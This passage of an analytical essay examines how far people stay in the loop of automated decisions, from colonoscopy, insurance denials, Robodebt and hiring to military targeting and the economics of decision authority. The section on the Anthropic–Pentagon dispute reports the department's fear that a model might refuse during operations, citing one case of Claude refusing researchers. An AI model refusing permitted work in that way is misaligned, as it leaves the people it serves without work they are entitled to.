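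Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance was part of the cause. Poland's suspension of its national screening programme on 1 January 2022 may also have contributed. It freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, so the doctors saw different patients and may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

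Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they had built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, the study measured a loss of attention, and the doctors might recover quickly.

A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years after it installed detection software in half its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that the groups examined with and without the software were similar. In the rooms without it, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept a higher detection rate, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, welcomed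 the result but noted that the study team included developers of the software.

The evidence that AI reduces doctors' skill at colonoscopy is fairly weak. If the loss were steady, it should have been greater after three years than after three months, and the studies did not find that. But doctors in both studies still did about half of their colonoscopies without the software, so they got much more practice than a loan officer who never judges a loan alone.

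### A physician's signature on a denial

An alert, skilled reviewer can still have no influence if the employer penalizes disagreement. Critics of the American health insurer UnitedHealth say this happened with nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient leaving hospital with records of about six million earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. UnitedHealth used it for older people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US public insurance scheme.

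In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, Ross and Herman (2023) of the health news site STAT reported that managers first told employees to keep stays within 3 per cent of the algorithm's estimate, then tightened the target to 1 per cent for 2023. For an estimate of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Employees who missed the target could be disciplined or fired.

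UnitedHealth says that nH Predict's estimate helps staff tell families and care homes what help a patient may need, and does not decide coverage. It says physicians make the decisions to deny care, using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Both accounts could be true. A physician may apply the official criteria to each case but rely on a file from an employee who has to meet the target. If the employee stresses that the patient can walk again and barely mentions that she lives alone up two flights of stairs, an honest physician may sign the denial.

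Patients' families sued the insurer in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and that those who did won more than 90 per cent of the time. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and the insurer would learn almost nothing about the other 9,980 denials. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figures don't show that 90 per cent of all denials were wrong. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract to go ahead. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

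A target like this can also make the software look more accurate than it is. If staff end payment on the predicted day and the patient goes home because the family can't afford to pay, the records show a stay of the predicted length. Anyone who later checks the prediction against those records will conclude that it was right.

### Where the next reviewers come from

Today's reviewers usually learned their job by doing the work that software now does. Bainbridge noticed the same thing in 1983, when former manual operators were running automated plants with skills that the next generation would never acquire.

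Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "Missing Junior Loop". Junior staff become good enough to check others by first handling thousands of simple cases, which are also the first cases a firm automates. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves their wages immediately, but years later it lacks the reviewers they would have become. Firms already have little reason to pay for training, since a trained officer can leave for a rival.

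Suppose the bank has 20 senior loan officers, two of whom retire each year, and a junior needs five years to replace one. If the bank stops hiring juniors, nothing seems wrong for the first five years, because juniors already in training replace the seniors who retire. After that, it loses two seniors a year and has only ten left by year ten. If it then starts hiring again, the first recruits qualify in year 15, just as the last of the old seniors retires.

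The shortage makes checking more expensive long before that. In Catalini and colleagues' model, each check costs twice as much if the reviewer has half the experience but earns the same wage, so the bank has a stronger reason to stop checking.

Juniors who keep their jobs may learn less if AI does most of the thinking. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI while learning a task may never develop the basic skills they would need to oversee it. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students describe how this can happen. Some who got stuck used AI even more, which did not always help. One said the AI began to change many things at once in parts of the project that were new to them, which made it hard to tell if it was on the right track. Another felt ashamed to rely on AI instead of their own knowledge. These accounts don't measure what anyone learned.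 Neither of the two colonoscopy studies included beginners, so they can't show whether AI keeps beginners from learning.

Junior staff can still be trained after their work is automated. The bank has files on thousands of old loans and knows which borrowers repaid. A trainee could judge 50 of these loans in a day and see the result after each one, whereas her predecessors waited years for it. She would learn less about talking to an applicant, and the bank would have to pay her while she produced nothing. Like any other training, this is most likely to happen where a law or a customer requires skilled reviewers.

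### How well the remedies work

Most proposed remedies are meant to make reviewers think before they approve. *The Socratic PAUSE* recommends that researchers pause before letting an AI-assisted result shape an important decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the machine's output.

Some evidence supports this approach. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. People followed wrong advice less often than when they simply saw the advice with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Firms that sell review software may therefore hesitate to include them. A pause also slows every decision, and reviewers can spend it on something other than the case.

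Telling people to check everything carefully doesn't seem to help much. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that had graded students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline marks. These workshops were about how people experienced the task, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

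Money and feedback have a clearer effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, but still followed most of them. Participants with these incentives solved 46 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, and 64 per cent when they had no chatbot. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

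A loan officer would probably gain less from feedback than these participants did. Their chatbot was wrong half the time, so they soon found they couldn't trust it. If the bank's software is wrong once in 200 loans, feedback will nearly always show that the officer was right to agree with it.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work so that they keep their skills. The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing this, because doctors in both worked with and without the software. Detection fell in one study but did not fall in the other. Neither study compared these doctors with doctors who always used the software, so the value of rotation is unknown. If the software is better than the staff, unassisted work also means that some customers or patients get a worse decision for the sake of practice.

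Planted errors can make up for the shortage of real ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. If an officer sees 1,000 loans a month with five real errors, adding 45 planted ones raises the share of faulty files from one in 200 to about one in 20. The bank can tell him at once which planted errors he missed and reward him for those he caught, as in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

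It also gets an estimate of his detection rate. If he catches 30 of the 45, the rate is about 67 per cent, give or take 14 points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, different work or retraining. They prefer a mixture of measures to any single one, and warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

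Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the officer will learn to recognise the fakes. Imitating real errors is easy enough with forged payslips, which every bank has seen, but much harder with a kind of mistake that the software has only just started to make.

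## Which decisions are already made without people

In some organisations, software makes decisions without human approval, so there are no reviewers left to lose attention or skill. Securities trading and consumer lending reached that point years ago. Courts have hardly moved towards it, and the US military is now rewriting its rules.

### Trading and lending

People used to make most trades in shares and futures by shouting on an exchange floor or by telephone. Programs now choose the price, size and timing of most orders, within limits that people set. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2015), a study by economists at the US futures regulator, found an automated order on at least one side of nearly 80 per cent of trading in currency futures, but only around 40 per cent in agricultural futures. These figures are more than a decade old, and they include cases in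 which a fund manager decided to buy and a program only split the purchase into smaller orders.

A trader can still switch a program off, but can't judge its trades one by one. On 1 August 2012, staff at the US brokerage Knight Capital had just updated the software on seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending unintended orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which later fined the firm, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. Knight's staff were on the loop and had the authority to step in, but they didn't work out what was happening in time. US exchanges also halt all trading automatically, without waiting for a person to decide, if the main share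 index falls 7 per cent in a day.

In consumer lending, the credit score replaced the loan officer, spreading through American banks after FICO introduced a general-purpose score in 1989. Upstart, a US company that arranges personal loans for banks, reported that in 2024 software handled about nine in ten of its loans from first request to payout, with no human involvement. Its staff and the banks still set the rules, and a refused customer can apply elsewhere.

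Upstart's figure counts only loans that it made, so it doesn't show whether a person looks at refusals. If 100 people apply and 30 get a loan, about 27 of those loans go through without a person, but the figure excludes the other 70 applications.

### Robodebt

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, compares the income that recipients declare with the income that employers report to the tax office. Staff used to pick out the mismatches most likely to be real and investigate about 20,000 a year, contacting employers where necessary. The government tested an automated scheme, which Australians called Robodebt, from 2015 and rolled it out in 2016. Under this scheme, the agency started about 20,000 cases a week.

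The software took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in ten fortnights, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other 16. Her average was A$500 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight of her claim, although she had earned nothing then. The agency wrote to her automatically and asked her to correct the record, which could mean finding payslips several years old. If she did not reply, the software used the average, calculated a debt and passed it on for collection.

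None of this needed AI, since the central step was a division by 26. Officials no longer had to check a mismatch before it became a debt. Recipients had to do the checking instead, at their own expense, and many had neither the records nor the time.

Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, put the total at 433,000 people and A$1.7 billion in supposed debts. The Federal Court found that the government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people. Mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

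The scheme took years to reverse. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question and the letters continued. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato had no valid basis, and it stopped relying on averages alone. It announced refunds in 2020 and settled a class action in 2021. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method did not fit the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

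### The United Arab Emirates' plan

Robodebt automated one step in one agency. The United Arab Emirates has a much broader plan, which its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced on 23 April 2026. The government's own account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, sets a target of using agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) in half of all government sectors, services and operations within two years. Sheikh Mohammed described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said AI models can already act "without human intervention". The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the technology. The announcement does not name any decision that an official must still make.

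Most of the progress since then has been preparation. The government presented early agents for public services at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials, according to The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government*. In August, over 100 officials attended a workshop on using agents for policy and strategy as well as services. One official, Huda Al Hashimi, described the approach there as "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

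On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy for the project and a shared platform, FedAI, on which ministries will build and run their agents. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, lists targets that include training 80,000 federal employees and cutting the time government operations take by at least half. Two days later the government named 17 companies and other partners that will supply the platform, Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap* (2026). The public will get an assistant called Mira in March 2027, almost a year into the two-year period. It will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

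The description of the target has also softened. In April the government promised autonomous decision-making, but by November WAM was writing of "models supported by Agentic AI", and The National calls the same technology "assistive". The change may be partly due to translation, but it affects what would count as meeting the target. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of a finance company, says that 50 per cent is achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists. He expects trust and accountability to limit full autonomy in complex areas. On his reading, a service in which an official signs a letter drafted by an AI agent would count towards the target, even though a person would still be in the loop.

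Another target is to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government output by 90 per cent. Without a published error rate for today's officials, nobody outside the government can tell whether it has met that target.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that a caseworker's mistake hurts one person, while an agent's can hurt thousands before anyone notices. They add that when an agent acts in many steps, people may be unable to trace which step went wrong, and citizens end up having to prove their innocence, as they did under Robodebt. They also object to judging ministries by speed of adoption, which they call a seller's measure of success. Their evidence comes from older and simpler systems, including one that set hours of home care in Arkansas, and a modern agent might read a payslip that Robodebt ignored. But their point about speed applies whatever the technology,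 because a minister who is judged on fast adoption has a reason to drop human checks even where those checks do more good than harm.

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for visitor visas. The software can find that a routine applicant is eligible, but only an officer can refuse anyone.

### Hiring and dismissal

Many recruiters now see only the applications that software has scored or filtered. In a California discrimination lawsuit, the software company Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools over the period in question. The figure doesn't show how many of those applicants a person considered, and Workday says that its customers make the decisions.

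The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company whose software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. According to the commission, the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. One applicant discovered that nobody had read her application when she applied again with a later date of birth and the company offered her an interview.

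Official statistics on managing staff are broader but vaguer. In *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 managers in six countries. About 90 per cent of firms in the United States used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent across four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. These figures include firms whose software only plans shifts, so they are upper limits on the share of firms that let software make serious decisions, such as whom to dismiss.

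Automated dismissal has gone furthest in work that people get through an app. Several drivers in Britain and Portugal lost their Uber accounts after Uber's software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that a team of specialists had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided that this review had been little more than symbolic and that Uber had dismissed the drivers by automated decision, which they learned only because they had sued for their data.

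### Courts

Judges still decide who goes to jail, though in the United States many of them first see a computed risk score, which they are free to ignore. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider the score and made release without a cash payment the default for people with low or moderate scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges departed from the default more often than they followed it. Releases rose at first, but the gain faded within a few years as judges returned to their old habits. The model that Kleinberg and colleagues tested on New York bail cases would probably have done better than the judges on the outcomes the study measured, but no American state has let a model make the final decision.

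Some courts have automated the handling of undisputed claims. In Germany, a creditor can ask a court for an order to pay. A computer checks that the form is complete and issues the order, and no judge looks at whether the debt is real. The debtor then has two weeks to object, and an objection can take the case to an ordinary hearing before a judge. The method works because most such debts are undisputed, but it gives little protection to a debtor who doesn't open the letter.

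Private arbitration may be the next step. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it takes effect.

### Medicine

Doctors still make most diagnoses, though the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. Nearly all of them give information to a doctor. An important exception is the system now called LumineticsCore, which the agency authorised in 2018 to look for eye damage caused by diabetes. A nurse photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides, without a doctor having to read the pictures, whether to send the patient to a specialist.

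Few American doctors were quick to adopt AI devices that check people with diabetes for eye disease. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found that these were one of only two kinds of AI device to pass 10,000 insurance claims in about five years. By comparison, roughly 38 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors advise most of them to have their eyes checked regularly.

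A smaller change has been tested in breast screening, where European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a trial of about 80,000 Swedish women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used software to score each image and send the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, so a person still looked at every image. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found at least as many cancers.

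Utah went further in January 2026, when it let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone, and the trial excludes drugs that people often misuse. A doctor has already chosen the medicine in every case, so the AI decides only whether the patient should continue with it.

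People have less influence over some decisions about who pays for treatment. UnitedHealth's nH Predict is one example. Another is a system at the insurer Cigna that, ProPublica (2023) reported, flagged claims for tests and treatments that did not match a list of approved diagnoses. Company doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches, turning down more than 300,000 in two months at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna replied that the system dealt with simple tests that patients had already received and that it sped up payment. A doctor signed each denial, so a count based on signatures would classify all 300,000 as human decisions.

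### Which step of a strike software performs

The US military divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a unit is looking for a rocket launcher. Software compares drone video with intercepted signals and flags a vehicle that looks like one (find). It works out the vehicle's position (fix), follows it (track) and may propose which aircraft should attack with which bomb (target). An officer approves the attack before anyone fires (engage), and analysts examine the damage afterwards (assess). The officer's approval relies on the software's earlier work. If the vehicle is a water truck, the officer has to notice the mistake from the same video the software used.

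The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile, assess the threat and fire by itself, because the crew would have only seconds to react. A sailor turns the automatic mode on and can turn it off, so the sailor is "on the loop".

The most detailed claims about human approval of strikes in a recent war concern Gaza. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in just over five 40-hour weeks. Israel's military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.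 No outside body has published records that would settle the disagreement.

Faster warfare leaves less time for human approval. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column that first ran in the Financial Times, armies have cut the time from spotting a target to striking it from hours to minutes, and sometimes seconds. The Pentagon expects this trend to change who starts an attack. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg journalists describe targeting principles that the US military revised in April 2026. In the principles, officers contrast current systems, in which "a human initiates actions", with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The officers add that the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require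 the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and they acknowledge serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the principles, because the official described current practice and the principles also cover future systems.

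### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Who may remove people from these decisions became a public dispute in February 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive wrote that US forces used the company's model, Claude, extensively for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

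The department wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and he gave the company until the evening of 27 February to agree, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Officials had already warned that they could cancel the contract, name Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or invoke a Cold War law to use Claude without the company's consent (Fortune, 2026). The department later justified its demand in court by arguing that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

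Amodei said he excluded autonomous weapons because the best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough". That objection might not apply to better systems. The company told Fortune that the department's compromise wording would have let officials set the safeguards aside whenever they liked. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one implied that his company was a danger to national security and another that its product was essential.

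The two sides could not agree, even if neither wanted weapons without human involvement, and one reason is that they may have meant different things by this. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. For example, an officer might send a drone to a valley for two hours with orders to destroy any tank it finds. A human has then chosen the place, the time and the type of target, but no human approves the attack on a particular tank. The directive in force since 2023 does not settle this case. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and President Trump ordered an update in June. The other reason concerns who has the last word, since the department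 can rewrite its own directive but could not have changed a contract without Anthropic's agreement.

In early March the department named Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company sued. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers a risk from "any person", not just from an adversary, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority found that the department reasonably feared a refusal during operations, even if Anthropic meant no harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department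 Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the evidence included a time when Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, arguing that the judges overlooked evidence of retaliation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic seeks rehearing in Pentagon supply chain risk case*.

The judges were interpreting laws about government purchasing, so neither ruling decides how much human control a weapon needs.

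### Comparing the fields

The table compares eight decisions. Several entries are rough judgments, and "feedback" means how soon the organisation learns that it made a mistake.

| Decision | Where people are now | Stakes of one decision | Feedback | Pressure from rivals | Can those affected resist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to buy or sell shares | On or over the loop | Low | Seconds | Strong | Yes |
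| Consumer loan | Mostly over the loop | Varies | Months | Strong | Partly |
| Robodebt notice | Over the loop | High | Years | None | Hardly |
| Rejection of a job applicant | Varies, often unknown | High | Almost none | Moderate | Hardly |
| Bail or sentence | In the loop | High | Slow and partial | None | Yes, through lawyers |
| Diagnosis | In the loop, with exceptions | High | Varies | Weak | Partly |
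| Shooting down a missile | On the loop | High | Seconds | Strong | No |
| Strike on a suspected militant | In the loop, sometimes nominally | High | Poor | Strong | No |

Low stakes, fast feedback and competition each fail to explain some of the decisions that organisations have automated. Low stakes could explain share trading but not Robodebt. Fast feedback explains more cases, including trading, missile defence and, to some extent, lending. It doesn't explain hiring, where software rejects applicants even though employers almost never find out that someone they rejected would have been excellent. Competition can't explain Robodebt, since Centrelink has no rivals. Wanting to save money was enough reason for the government to automate those decisions.

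Weak resistance from the people affected fits the cases that the other explanations do not fit. Benefit recipients, job applicants and Uber drivers have little money for lawyers, and each of them usually sees only one decision. Resistance also affects how long a bad system lasts. When Knight's program failed, the firm lost $460 million of its own money and stopped it within the hour. Robodebt's errors cost other people money, and the scheme continued for three years after its national launch.

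Decisions seem to become fully automated under two sets of conditions. In trading, lending and missile defence, rivals or enemies act fast and mistakes soon become visible. In benefits and some hiring, the caseload is large, human checks cost money, and the people harmed by mistakes can do little about them. Eight cases are too few to test this, and the second group consists largely of systems that became known because they failed, since systems that pay benefits correctly don't prompt public inquiries.

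The comparison also complicates premise 2, the claim that each decision goes to whoever makes it best for the price. Robodebt's software was worse than the staff it replaced, and the government used it because it was cheap. In other fields, people have kept their roles long after machines could do the work. An airliner first landed automatically with paying passengers in 1965, and airliners still carry two pilots. Eye screening and bail are further examples. Whether a decision can be automated is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to when people will stop making it.

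### Gaps in the record

Governments and companies mostly count systems, not decisions. The American list of AI medical devices has one line for each program, whether nobody bought it or it reads a million scans. Firms also choose which numbers to publish, and Upstart has a reason to publish a high automation rate because investors like to see one.

Figures on what reviewers do are much rarer. Britain asks government departments to publish a record of each important algorithm they use, including how staff review its output, but the template has no field for how often staff disagree with it. Kentucky is unusual because Stevenson could use its court records to compare the judges' decisions with the default. Without such data, an outsider can't tell whether an office's staff check the decisions or just sign them. A low rate of disagreement may mean either that the reviewer is careless or that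 the machine is accurate, so the office would also have to publish how often each was wrong.

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring public reporting on automated decisions. Social media platforms must report how they use automation to remove content, estimate how often the automation errs, and state how many removals they reversed after a complaint. Companies do not have to publish equivalent information about job applications.

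Military records are the hardest to obtain. According to NDTV, the latest public edition of the US targeting doctrine dates from 2018, and Bloomberg's journalists learned of the April changes only because they saw a copy of the revised version.

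## What keeps people in the decision

American judges still decide who gets bail, and airliners still carry two pilots, though machines have long been able to do much of that work. Something other than software quality must be keeping people in these roles, and economists, lawyers and psychologists have suggested several possible reasons. Whether people stay permanently depends on which of these reasons still hold as AI improves.

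### People work harder when they have the last word

An employer may want a person to make a decision even if the employer would prefer the AI system's choices. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) argue this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, building on a standard economic model of authority. In their model, a person with the final say tries harder to find out which choice is right, and that effort is useful whenever the AI doesn't know.

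Suppose a branch of the bank can back one local business this year. One candidate is best for the bank. Another is the loan officer's favourite, perhaps because he likes the owner. Some of the others would lose so much money that backing nobody is better than picking blindly. At first nobody knows which is which, and the model then runs in four steps:

1. The bank gives the last word to the officer or to the software.
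2. The officer decides how hard to investigate. He learns what every business is worth with probability *e*, and a higher *e* costs him more effort.
3. The software learns the same thing with probability *E*, at no extra cost.
4. Whichever of them lacks the last word reports what it has found, and the other chooses.

The bank earns *B* from its best candidate and *αB* from the officer's favourite. The officer gets a benefit *b* from his favourite and *βb* from the bank's. Both *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1, and the closer they are to 1, the more the bank and the officer agree. If the officer has the last word, the bank expects

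*eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*,

because he backs his favourite when he can identify it and otherwise takes the software's advice. If the software has the last word, the bank expects

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

For the same effort from the officer, the bank does better when the software decides, but the officer may then make less effort. If he has the last word, a successful investigation gets him his favourite instead of the software's recommendation, so success is worth (1 − *Eβ*)*b* to him. If the software decides, his findings matter only when it has found nothing, so success is worth (1 − *E*)*b*, which is less if *β* is below 1. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". The officer slackens because he expects his effort to matter rarely, whereas an overworked reviewer might do so from tiredness.

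In the example below, the bank's best candidate earns it £100, the officer's favourite earns it £90, and he likes the bank's choice half as much as his own. (His benefit *b* is 0.6, and effort costs him *e*²/2.)

| Software succeeds | Officer succeeds if he decides | Officer succeeds if software decides | Bank's return if he decides | Bank's return if software decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 30% | £68 | £64 |
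| 80% | 36% | 12% | £84 | £82 |
| 95% | 32% | 3% | £93 | £95 |
| 100% | 30% | 0% | £97 | £100 |

With these values, the bank should leave the decision with the officer until the software succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time. (The paper prints a simplified condition under which the software would win at every level in this example. That condition has the two effort levels the wrong way round and doesn't follow from the paper's own equations.)

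The model also implies that an employer may prefer worse software. Suppose the officer cares so much about his choice (*b* = 1) that without software he would always succeed and the bank would earn £90. If the bank installs software that succeeds half the time, but still lets him make the final decision, his success rate falls to 75 per cent and the bank earns £80. Athey and colleagues suggest that some employers would do best with AI that is less reliable than it could be. Others might choose "antagonistic" AI, which makes recommendations the employee dislikes so much that he works hard to avoid them.

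This force gets weaker as AI improves. Once *E* reaches *α*, the software should decide regardless of how the officer responds, and Athey and colleagues say that an employer would give a perfect AI the last word. The model also leaves out other ways an employer can motivate people. The bank could pay the officer a bonus for every good business he found that the software had missed, which would give him a reason to investigate even if he had no authority over the decision.

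A person might still be worth keeping for what he knows. In the model of Amin and colleagues, someone who combines his own information perfectly with the machine's always improves the decision, but by less as the machine becomes more precise. Suppose his information and common knowledge each have a precision of 1, and his information doesn't overlap with the machine's. He cuts the expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.33 when the machine's precision is 1, but only from 0.091 to 0.083 when it is 10. His wage stays the same, so by the break-even rule even an ideal reviewer eventually costs more than he saves.

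### The last human task

Another economic argument is that automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, start from the fact that many jobs fail if any part of them fails, just as the failure of a rubber seal, the O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. When a machine takes over some of the tasks in such a job, the worker can concentrate on the others, which raises the quality of the whole.

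*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an article in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, sets out the mathematics. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. Output is the product of all the qualities. If machines do *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, output changes from

(*ah*/*n*)ⁿ to *θ*ᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

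Suppose a loan officer has eight hours for four tasks, and spending two hours on a task gives a quality of 1. His output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Machines then take over three of the tasks and do them as well as he did. He spends all eight hours on the fourth, say judging the applicant's plans, and its quality rises to 4. Output is now 4. Replacing him with a machine that judged plans only as well as he used to would bring it back down to 1.

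The bank also has to pay him, though. If each unit of output earns £100 and he costs £80 a day, the bank makes £320 a day with him, ignoring the cost of the machines. To make more without him, it needs a machine that judges plans at a quality above 3.2. Now suppose he notices how much he is worth and gets a rise to £250 a day. The bank then makes £150 a day with him, so it would gain by replacing him with a machine with a quality of just over 1.5, even though the machine would do the job far worse.

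Imas's article also argues that a firm's incentive to automate grows as human tasks disappear. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ the worker afterwards. If it is the worker's last task, the firm saves the whole wage. A reader's comment under the article applies this to office workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may automate tasks in bundles, even when the technology improves smoothly. *Automation, Partial and Full* describes the same reversal for complex tasks in general, with demand for human work rising while machines can do only some of the steps and falling once they can do them all.

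Human checks may be especially likely to be automated, because they often sit between steps that machines perform. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that a step is more likely to go to AI if the steps next to it already have. Handing work back and forth between people and machines takes time, so a firm may automate a step even when a person does it better.

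Economists who study growth apply the bottleneck argument to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that tasks are "weak links", so that plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose making a loan consists of two equally important tasks, scoring and approving. If the elasticity of substitution between them (how easily one can stand in for the other) is one half, output is

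*Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂).

When scoring and approving are both at a level of 100, output is 50. If software makes scoring unlimited, output rises only to 100, because people still do the approving.

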